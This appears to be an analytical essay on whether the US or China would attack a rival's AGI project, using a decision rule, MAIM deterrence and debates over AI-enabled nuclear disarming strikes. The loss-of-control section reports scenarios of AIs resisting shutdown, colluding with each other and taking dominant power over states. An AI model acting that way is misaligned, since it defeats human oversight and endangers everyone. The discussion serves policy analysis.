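# Whether National Leaders Would Judge a Rival's AGI Project Worth Risking War

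## What must a leader believe before attacking a rival's AGI project?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several American companies are openly trying to build it, and some developers in China want to. Some strategists think the first country to succeed could dominate all the others. If they are right, a government that saw its rival getting close might use force to stop it. The two countries furthest ahead in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so such an attack could end very badly for whoever ordered it. Whether a leader would order it anyway depends on a handful of beliefs about AI, the rival and war.

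### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that at least equals the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Karl Mueller, who studies strategy at the RAND Corporation, adds the requirement that AGI be able to improve itself without human help, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). This ability is why enthusiasts expect explosive economic growth and transformed armies, so using Mueller's definition means accepting part of the case for alarm from the start.

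How people define AGI can change what they want to do about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

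Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fast route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and each improvement speeds up the next. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival's small lead could then become a very large one before anyone could react.

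A decisive advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the term "decisive strategic advantage" and require that the holder could keep it indefinitely. The definition is very demanding because it includes nuclear-armed rivals. A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces could still destroy an attacker's cities after absorbing a first strike. To dictate terms to such a state, a country would have to overcome that ability, for example by finding all its submarines and mobile launchers or by building an effective missile defence. A decisive advantage therefore corresponds to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", which eliminates nuclear deterrence, and not to "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue others but leaves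 deterrence intact.

Writers on AI often confuse "preventive" and "preemptive" attacks. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard usage. A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to strike and would rather strike first, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. It attacks preventively when the danger is further off but it expects the balance to shift against it, and would rather fight sooner than later. *Striking First* gives Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as examples of preventive attacks. An attack on an AGI project would almost always be preventive, because a rival still training a model is not about to attack with it. Such an attack could involve missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or the assassination of researchers. International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence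 but usually does not accept prevention.

A threat is credible to the degree that a rival believes the state making it would carry it out. Patell and Guest note that in game theory, the rival believes this because following through would be the rational choice when the moment came. The credibility of a threat to attack an AGI project therefore depends on how much the rival thinks the threatening state would gain by attacking.

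### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy in which states deter each other from aggressive bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures that escalate from espionage and covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants and, if all else fails, to missile strikes and wider hostilities. They hold that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers. The strategy assumes that states will see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, because a rival that lost control of its AI would endanger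 everyone and one that kept control would have power over every other state. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is among those who doubt that anybody would believe the threat of sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that superintelligence could overturn the nuclear balance and that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." They argue for the first claim, which is about the technology, at length. The second is a prediction about leaders, and it could be false even if the technology proves as powerful as its proponents expect. They support it mostly with the general idea that states guard their relative power, plus a couple of cases from the early nuclear age in which people contemplated striking first.

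### A rule for attacking

What would have to be going on in a leader's head for the prediction to come true? At least four beliefs, all held at the same time:

- The rival's project could yield a decisive advantage. Call the chance of this *p*.
- The rival would use the advantage to do grave harm. Call the chance of this *u*, and the size of the loss *L*.
- An attack would stop the project. Call the chance of this *s*.
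- The war would cost less than the harm it avoided. Call the expected cost of the war *C*, with the risk of escalation counted in.

Put together, they give a rule: attack only if **p × u × s × L > C**.

A leader who never attacks faces an expected loss of p × u × L. A leader who attacks loses C whatever happens, and still faces the same expected loss if the attack fails, which has probability 1 − s. Attacking therefore reduces that expected loss by p × u × s × L, and is worthwhile only if this reduction exceeds C.

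Suppose a leader puts the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage at 0.2, the chance that the rival would use it to inflict the feared loss at 0.5, and the chance that an attack would work at 0.8. If the feared loss is set at 100, attacking averts an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 8. If the expected loss from war is 4, attacking is better than never attacking, though waiting to learn more might be better than both. If the expected loss from war is 15, attacking is worse than never attacking. To favor attacking in that case, with the other estimates unchanged, the leader would need to put the chance of a decisive advantage above 0.375, nearly double the original estimate.

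The risk of escalation alone can account for much of the difference between 4 and 15. Suppose the leader counts the attack and the expected limited retaliation as a loss of 2, and a nuclear war as a loss of 100, equal to the loss the leader is trying to avoid. Then a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war gives C = 4, and a 13 per cent chance gives C = 15. The decision flips at 6 per cent, and probably no adviser could tell the leader with confidence whether the real chance is higher or lower.

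These numbers are only illustrations, and real leaders do not calculate this way. Mueller observes that major wars often happen because clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions. The rule is still useful for showing where a disagreement lies. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly treat the decision to speed up AGI development as a matter of whether the perceived benefits of getting there first exceed the perceived risks. They acknowledge that this leaves out a good deal. They also assume that both countries see the benefits and risks identically, which is reasonable for studying a race but would be a bad assumption for studying preventive attack, where so much depends on one side fearing what the other thinks harmless.

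Because the terms on the left are multiplied, doubt about any one of them lowers the whole product. Patell and Guest list three things that a country competing with the United States might doubt: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would want to use it against them. The first two are both part of p, and the third is u. A leader who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival will get it if it is, would reach the example's figure of 0.2 for p. A leader might also expect the advantage to be temporary, which would make L smaller.

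Fear that an AI will escape its makers gives a leader a reason to attack even if the leader thinks the rival is completely benign. Because this fear doesn't depend on the rival's intentions, it belongs on the left side as a separate term, outside u.

Besides casualties and ruined cities, C includes the diplomatic isolation, damage to reputation and trouble at home that *Striking First* lists among the drawbacks of attacking first. These can be decisive. In October 1973 Israel saw considerable military advantage in preempting Egypt but held back because of the political consequences. The same study classifies decisions by how certain the enemy threat is and how much better it is to strike first than to be struck. The choice is fairly easy when both are high, and leaders turn to deterrence when both are low. A rival's AGI project falls into one of the harder classes, because the possible loss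 is enormous but the threat may never materialise. Waiting could be ruinous, but a needless attack could also be very damaging, and leaders have trouble winning support for a war against something that might not happen.

A government that fears an attack on its own AI projects can use the same rule to find ways to discourage one. Mueller sorts its options into three groups, which match the letters in the rule fairly well. It can protect its AI industry by hardening, hiding and duplicating facilities, which lowers s. In the example, cutting s from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the left side to 3, so an attack is no longer worthwhile even when C is 4. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base much of their strategy on this kind of resilience. The government can also threaten retaliation, which raises C, or reassure the rival about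 what it would do with AGI, which lowers u. Patell and Guest point out that the reassurance need not be complete, only enough to keep the rival below the threshold for war.

### What leaders believe and what is true

Every term in the rule is a leader's estimate, which may be wrong. Mueller's central point, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is that deterrence and stability depend less on how fast the world is approaching AGI, and what follows when somebody gets there, than on what decision-makers believe about those things. The volume's editors add that even if a disarming first strike with AGI's help is technically impossible, fear that a rival is about to become capable of one could prompt an attack.

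Mueller sets two conditions for the AI race to cause wars that would not otherwise happen. First, the race must give leaders a motive for using force, such as insecurity, hubris, hatred or confusion, or strengthen one they already have. Second, deterrence must fail, meaning that leaders decide force is a good idea given what they believe about its consequences and risks. In the rule, p, u and L describe the motive, which is what a leader expects to lose if the rival's project succeeds (strategists call this the stakes). The decision also depends on s and C, so a leader may be very frightened by a rival's project and still not attack it.

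Some leaders may never have a motive to attack. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a fast follower, a state that lets its rival lead and then copies, steals or buys the results. Attacking American laboratories would then be self-defeating, because it would destroy what China's spies were trying to collect. The leading state can have a motive too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

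False beliefs about AGI could make a leader more or less likely to attack. A leader who overrates it may start an unnecessary war. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are more likely to underrate it for now, since policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think this could change, especially if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Mazarr, who considers a sudden and total advantage improbable, grants that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. He adds that so far neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking in these terms.

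Deterrence also depends on what the threatened government thinks the other side's leader believes. In the example with C at 15, if the leader privately puts p at 0.4, the left side is 16 and he will attack. His rival, who has heard him call superintelligence a fantasy, assumes he puts p at 0.1. That gives 4, so she thinks he is bluffing and keeps building. The threat fails to prevent war, even though both leaders reasoned correctly from what they believed.

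## What could a rival's superhuman AI take from a country?

In the rule for attacking, L is the size of the loss a leader fears, and leaders can fear very different losses. A rival with superhuman AI might destroy a state, overthrow its rulers, take away its military lead and its allies, or take only its markets. Many leaders would run some risk of nuclear war to save the state, but few would do so to save an export industry.

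### Survival

Patell and Guest call the worst case "trampling", using a decisive advantage in AI to end another state's existence. A state that wanted to trample a nuclear power would first have to disarm it, and experts disagree about whether AI could ever make that possible. The attacker could then invade, but would hardly need to, because a government that cannot retaliate has little choice but to accept the terms it is offered.

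Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee about five dangers that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had described in a paper the month before. One is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that it could destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. He asked the senators what the government would do if a lab announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. A cyberattack on that scale would be a disaster for the victim, but the victim could still use its nuclear missiles unless the attack also reached the systems that control them.

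A rival could also bring down a government without a military attack, and nuclear weapons are much less useful against this. The threat of nuclear retaliation works best against something sudden, obvious and easy to trace, like an invasion. Suppose an AI helped a foreign intelligence service publish officials' secret bank records, forge orders, get past the censors and work out which generals might change sides. No single step would justify a nuclear launch, and the government might not know who was responsible. A launch would get its own cities destroyed without restoring the generals' loyalty, and the officers ordered to carry it out might also be changing sides.

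The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in 1991, but they did not keep the Communist Party in power. That collapse had mostly internal causes, however, and nobody knows whether a foreign power could use AI to cause a similar one. Patell and Guest include influence operations among the things powerful AI might make possible, but they call all these capabilities speculative. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper which found that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans, but persuading an army to abandon its government is much harder than winning an argument.

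States have often fought great-power wars for survival, usually because another state invaded them. Fear of subversion has started such wars too. In 1914 Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, despite knowing Russia might join in, because its leaders thought Serbian-backed nationalism would break up their empire. The war led to the empire's collapse within four years. A government that cannot deter subversion may likewise be tempted to attack the source early, and having nuclear weapons would not remove the temptation.

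A leader who doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is close to one, has less reason to fear trampling, but those doubts would probably shrink as American systems improved. His fear would then depend on what he thought of American intentions, and Patell and Guest give two reasons he would be hard to reassure. A country's good behaviour while others can punish it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. Presidents also change, and the same president may want different things once he has the power to get them. Promises would not help much, because an aggressive government would make the same ones as a peaceful one, and would have even more to gain from not being attacked.

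A rival also might not be reassured that private companies, rather than the American government, are building the AI. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

### Rank

In Mitre's second problem, "systemic shifts", a country can lose its place in the world without anybody threatening to destroy it. AGI might favour armies that search for targets over armies that hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones, and the states that adapted best would gain. Mitre notes that in past military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. If China adapted faster, an American ally in Asia might decide that Washington could no longer defend it and come to terms with Beijing.

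*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025) describes eight futures. It defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that people can. In one future, "The New '90s", the US government takes direct control of AGI, shares it selectively and keeps it from its rivals, which can no longer challenge American leadership. In another, "Authoritarian Advantage", China gains influence across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and computing power, while the United States, busy with unemployment and unrest at home, pulls back from the world. Neither future requires a full decisive advantage, and the loser does not face conquest in either.

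History suggests that threatening a country's rank is more dangerous than it sounds. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow examined wars since 1648 and found that rising, great and dominant powers went to war far more often over their standing than over security or material interests. His result depends on judging which motive came first, which is hard because leaders who want glory usually say they are defending themselves. Rendall and colleagues argue instead that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage in power, but Lebow finds no support in his data for theories that explain war by shifts in the balance of power. If Lebow is right, a country that is publicly humiliated over AI could be more likely to go to war than one that quietly falls behind in capabilities.

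But Lebow also expects wars between such powers to become much rarer, because war no longer brings the standing it used to. Britain gave up first place to the United States without a fight, and the Soviet Union lost its empire without attacking anyone to save it. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war, but they have risked one. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a sign that the United States might gamble again to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, thought the missiles in Cuba barely changed the military balance, so President Kennedy was probably protecting American standing as much as American cities.

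### Prosperity

AI could also make a country poorer than it would have been, or leave it dependent on a rival's technology. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Mitre think that Washington pays too little attention to this kind of loss. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, summarise their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, which divides the competition with China into five races:

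- to develop the most advanced AI, including AGI
- to put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence agencies
- to spread it through the economy
- to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use
- to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both sides would lose

They think the United States narrowly leads the race to AGI but is in a much weaker position in the other four races. China already installs more industrial robots than any other country, and some of its factories run around the clock without human workers.

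A lead in AGI might not bring wealth very quickly either. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a country would still have to apply AGI to valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means. Accidents would also reduce the gains. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that reached advanced AI later but managed its risks better could end up ahead. Leaders who expect their country to catch up in this way have little reason to go to war over a rival's lead.

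Great powers have fought over trade, as England and the Dutch Republic did in the seventeenth century, but Lebow finds that material interests are rarely the main motive for war. An economic loss is most worrying when it threatens something larger. In 1941 the United States cut off the oil that Japan's navy ran on, and Japan's leaders went to war rather than accept decline.

Losing rank or markets is likelier than being trampled, because it can happen even if the rival has only a modest lead and means no harm. But an attack is also less likely to prevent it. Bombing a rival's best laboratory might delay its AGI, but the rival would still have the robots in its factories. Under the rule, the higher likelihood lowers the loss (L) needed to justify an attack, and the lower chance of success raises it. In the earlier example, with p at 0.2, u at 0.5, s at 0.8 and the cost of war at 4, L has to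 exceed 50 for an attack to be worthwhile, on a scale where nuclear war is 100. Now suppose a leader puts the chance of losing first place at 0.6 (p), thinks the loss would follow whatever the rival intended (so u is 1), and gives an attack a 0.2 chance of preventing it (s). L then has to exceed 33, so he would have to think coming second was at least a third as bad as nuclear war. If the cost of war were 15 instead of 4, L would have to exceed 125, which is worse than nuclear war.

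### The view from Washington and Beijing

American leaders have more international status to lose than Chinese leaders, because the United States has been the strongest power in the Pacific since 1945. The Chinese Communist Party cares most about staying in power. When the senior official Dai Bingguo listed China's core interests in 2009, he put its political system ahead of territory and economic growth.

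The same news could therefore alarm one government much more than the other. Suppose each government learned that the other had built an AI that could sway public opinion in any country. In the United States this would cause trouble at elections, but a president who lost office because of it would be replaced under the same constitution. In China it would threaten the control of information on which the Communist Party's rule depends. If each instead learned that the other's drones would soon dominate the western Pacific, the United States would be losing a position it had held for eighty years, while China would be failing to gain one, though its hopes of taking Taiwan would suffer.

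These differences make misunderstanding likely. An American official who talks about AI dominance may be thinking of markets and alliances, but a Chinese leader may hear a plan to overthrow the Party. He would then estimate L to be far higher than the Americans expected, and they might not understand why he was so frightened.

AGI could also help the Party. Pavel and colleagues imagine it making surveillance far more thorough and easing the "dictator's dilemma", the problem that subordinates tell an autocrat what he wants to hear. That assumes the AI would be loyal and truthful, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It isn't clear how much Beijing is counting on such benefits. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's.

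The last of Pavel and colleagues' futures, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", shows how the three kinds of loss could combine to push Beijing towards war. The United States pulls ahead in AI and denies China advanced chips. Chinese leaders fear economic strangulation, a weakening grip on the country and permanent inferiority, much as Japan's leaders feared decline before Pearl Harbor. They step up their efforts to control Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, and perhaps threaten to take the island by force. The scenario ends with a conflict that could escalate but has not yet become a war between the superpowers.

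Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, so this one shows only that such a path to war is conceivable. They also say Beijing might hold back because, unlike Japan in 1941, China has nuclear weapons and is deeply tied into the world economy, and because seizing the chip factories might not stop American AI. The scenario depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AGI. Mitre describes the same danger under "instability", another of his five problems, in which a country that misjudged a rival's abilities or intentions might strike first or build up its arms.

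### Loss of control

An AI that escaped human control would threaten its builders as well as their rivals. Mitre lists this among his five problems as "artificial entities", meaning AGIs that act on their own in the world and may resist being switched off. Pavel and colleagues describe a similar threat in "The AGI Coup", a scenario in which companies and armies rush to hand over important work to AGIs. The AGIs cooperate with each other, become too useful to turn off and end up as the dominant power, above both the United States and China. Mitre's remaining problem, "empowered nonexperts", also endangers everyone, since amateurs who learned from an AI how to make dangerous weapons could use them against anyone.

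A leader's response to this danger depends on whose AI he thinks is more likely to escape. Suppose an American president thinks the Chinese project has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the American one a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 34 per cent. Destroying the Chinese project would cut it to 5 per cent, so an attack looks tempting. If he instead puts both risks at 10 per cent, the combined chance is 19 per cent, and destroying the Chinese project would leave him with a 10 per cent risk and a war. An agreement to stop both projects would remove the whole risk if both sides kept to it. Each leader will probably think his own scientists are the more careful ones.

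People have drawn opposite conclusions from this danger. Rendall and colleagues describe Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the United States should race to stay ahead, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to make its AI safe. They reply that racing would leave less time for safety work and make cooperation on safety harder, and that China might attack before the United States succeeded. Kahl and Mitre want the United States to compete hard but also to share information with China about AI accidents and safety methods, as it worked with the Soviet Union to reduce the risks of nuclear weapons.

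Fear of a shared disaster does not produce cooperation by itself. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham and colleagues, models the race as a game between the United States and China. In its simplest version, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. The model suggests that both sides will have reasons to hurry until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A Chinese leader who was terrified of losing control of AI, but thought the Americans were not, would still have a reason to keep building.

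## Would the first country with AGI gain a decisive advantage?

The first country with AGI would probably not gain a decisive advantage unless progress after AGI were so sudden that rivals had no time to respond. In the rule for attacking, p is the chance that a rival's project yields a decisive advantage. People who think p is high expect the leading country to automate AI research, extend a lead of months into a much larger one, turn that lead into weapons, and use the weapons to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Someone who gave each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put p at about 24 per cent. These steps are claims about what the technology can do and how fast a state can use it, and leaders may believe something quite different.

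### From a lead of months to a disarming strike

The best-known case for a decisive advantage comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes his 2024 essays as examining how rapid progress could make even a small initial lead decisive. He expected armies without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years, and wrote that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

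A lead of months could matter. If automating research made AI progress ten times faster, a country that automated its research six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival started. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that chip production and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude, so rapid progress could go far before reaching a limit. The leading country could also use its AI to hinder the rival's research while building up its own economy, industry and eventually armed forces.

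Faster science particularly threatens nuclear forces because countries replace them so slowly. Work on the first of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of the twelve planned submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

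*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in detail how a country might use such a lead. An attacker would have to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, shoot down any missiles that survived, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks all this has been possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s because it would do most of the engineering. Radar satellites might detect the wakes of moving submarines and laser satellites might detect stationary ones, and underwater drones would then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks would reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo.

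Pimpale's argument depends on the cost of adding a weapon compared with the cost of countering one. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence runs out of money first. He predicts that AI would cut the interceptor's cost about tenfold, which would only make it as cheap as the missile. The defence would win if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold fall.

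Even a tenfold cost reduction looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. Research, development and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would still be a third to a half of today's level. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper, since design and testing make up most of the price of components such as a satellite's star tracker. He also assumes that the threatened country, having worse AI, could not cut its own costs to match.

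### What would have to go right

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues against a decisive advantage in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's models to superintelligence, because people have made sweeping military claims about all of them. In his account, nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. AGI would undo this only if it let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

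A disarming strike has to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles, software and people have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real target. An AI could run simulations, but they would rest on untested assumptions, so a leader could not tell whether a forecast of success was accurate. Small chances of failure also add up across many targets. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all.

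Meanwhile the defender would be trying to make the strike fail. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between plans by tossing coins in private. No AI could predict the choice, because it would lack the information. Decoys multiply the number of targets. If the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. A state can guard against hackers by "air-gapping" its command systems (cutting them off from outside networks) and protecting the radio links it still needs with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the weapons only for a while, so the attacker would still have to bomb them or topple the government before the weapons worked again.

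A state could also evade missile defences. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course unpredictably, and Fearon thinks that tracking large numbers of them among decoys would soon exceed what any computer could do. Even if the defences worked, a state could deliver nuclear bombs without missiles, by smuggling small ones into enemy cities or releasing underwater drones near enemy ports. Smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Worry about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

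Some of these remedies would themselves be frightening. A government that hid bombs in foreign ports would have to trust the people guarding them, and discovery of the bombs could start the war they were meant to deter. Fearon accepts that rushing to restore a second-strike capability would bring its own dangers, and claims only that a determined state could restore it.

Edward Geist of RAND goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues, in Fearon's summary, that results in theoretical computer science imply that no AI could combine the data from all the necessary sensors into a picture reliable enough for a disarming strike. Such results often concern exact answers to the hardest cases. A good approximation is enough for most purposes, but not for a disarming strike, because an approximate list of a rival's submarines would leave some of them able to fire.

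Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, came to a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast about global risks. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Their crews and commanders can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they are easier to protect. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could ruin the attacker.

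Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even a 95 per cent effective strike would be worth the gamble (Rodriguez, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*). China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, and such a strike would leave 30 of them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyberattack may be the most likely way to prevent retaliation, since the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are easier to reach than a bunker 700 metres underground. But Rodriguez notes that nobody can test malware on the real target.

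Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming work, also considers a decisive advantage unlikely. The attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. This is a hard test because even a small chance of retaliation can mean great expected harm. If retaliation would kill ten million people, a 5 per cent chance of it means 500,000 expected deaths.

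All of these arguments depend on the people who control the weapons staying loyal and sane. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and missile officers, and says he does not know what anyone could do about it. A government that feared subversion more than missiles would therefore find his chapter less reassuring.

### Rich and well armed, but not in control

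The country that leads in AI might become far richer than its rivals and have far better conventional weapons, but still be unable to disarm them. Before 1945, that advantage would often have been enough to conquer them. Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons have changed this. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's, and a tiny economy. It would be almost helpless against a determined great power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor another great power's protection. Its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not even managed to make it give up its weapons programme.

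Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger one, and a government defending its own existence will usually care more than one trying to end it. Winter-Levy similarly argues that although Russia's economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, the United States still cannot push Russia very far on anything Russian leaders consider vital.

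Better conventional weapons would still matter in places that neither side would fight a nuclear war to keep. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and thinks AI-guided targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground. The United States could thus lose much of its rank in Asia to a rival that was nowhere near a decisive advantage.

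### Slow adoption

Another argument for doubting a decisive advantage, separate from nuclear weapons, is that inventing a technology matters less than using it widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread new technologies through their economies, which were not always the ones that invented them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites earlier work by Ding and Allan Dafoe that draws a military lesson from this history. Armed forces need large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and an advanced AI does not provide the factories to make them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades to spread because people and organisations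 change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

People who have run armed forces tend to agree. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Fearon adds that a new weapon requires thousands of small decisions about factories, procedures and training, made by people who want different things.

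But a country does not have to transform its whole economy to gain a dangerous weapon. The Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb in about three years, long before nuclear technology had spread anywhere. The argument from slow adoption is stronger against plans like Pimpale's, which need huge numbers of satellites and interceptors, than against a cyberweapon, which needs no factory.

### Theft and catching up

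Rivals could also keep the leader's advantage small by copying its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who define AGI as AI that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, argue that AI good enough to overwhelm today's armies might be no use against a rival with AI only slightly worse. If AI capability came in numbered levels, level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. The leader therefore needs a large lead, but spies could steal the finished model. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, while stopping a well-funded state's top-priority operation requires level five. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation.

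Theft helps a lagging country less when AI progresses faster. A copy stolen three months ago is three months out of date at today's pace, but it would be the equivalent of thirty months out of date if AI research ran ten times faster. The thief would also need enough chips to run it in large numbers. Spying would therefore be least useful in an intelligence explosion, when the lagging country would need it most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that so fast an explosion might also leave no government in control of the result. That would make a decisive advantage for the leading state less likely, but it would do little to reassure its rivals.

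*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a model of two competing economies to examine when a lead grows and when it shrinks. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces data and profits, and the profits pay for more hardware. This feedback widens the lead, while knowledge leaking to the follower narrows it. In a simplified version of the model, the leader starts 10 per cent ahead. If feedback adds 30 per cent to the gap each year and leakage removes 20 per cent, the gap will reach about 26 per cent in ten years. If leakage removes 40 per cent instead, the gap will shrink to about 3.5 per cent.

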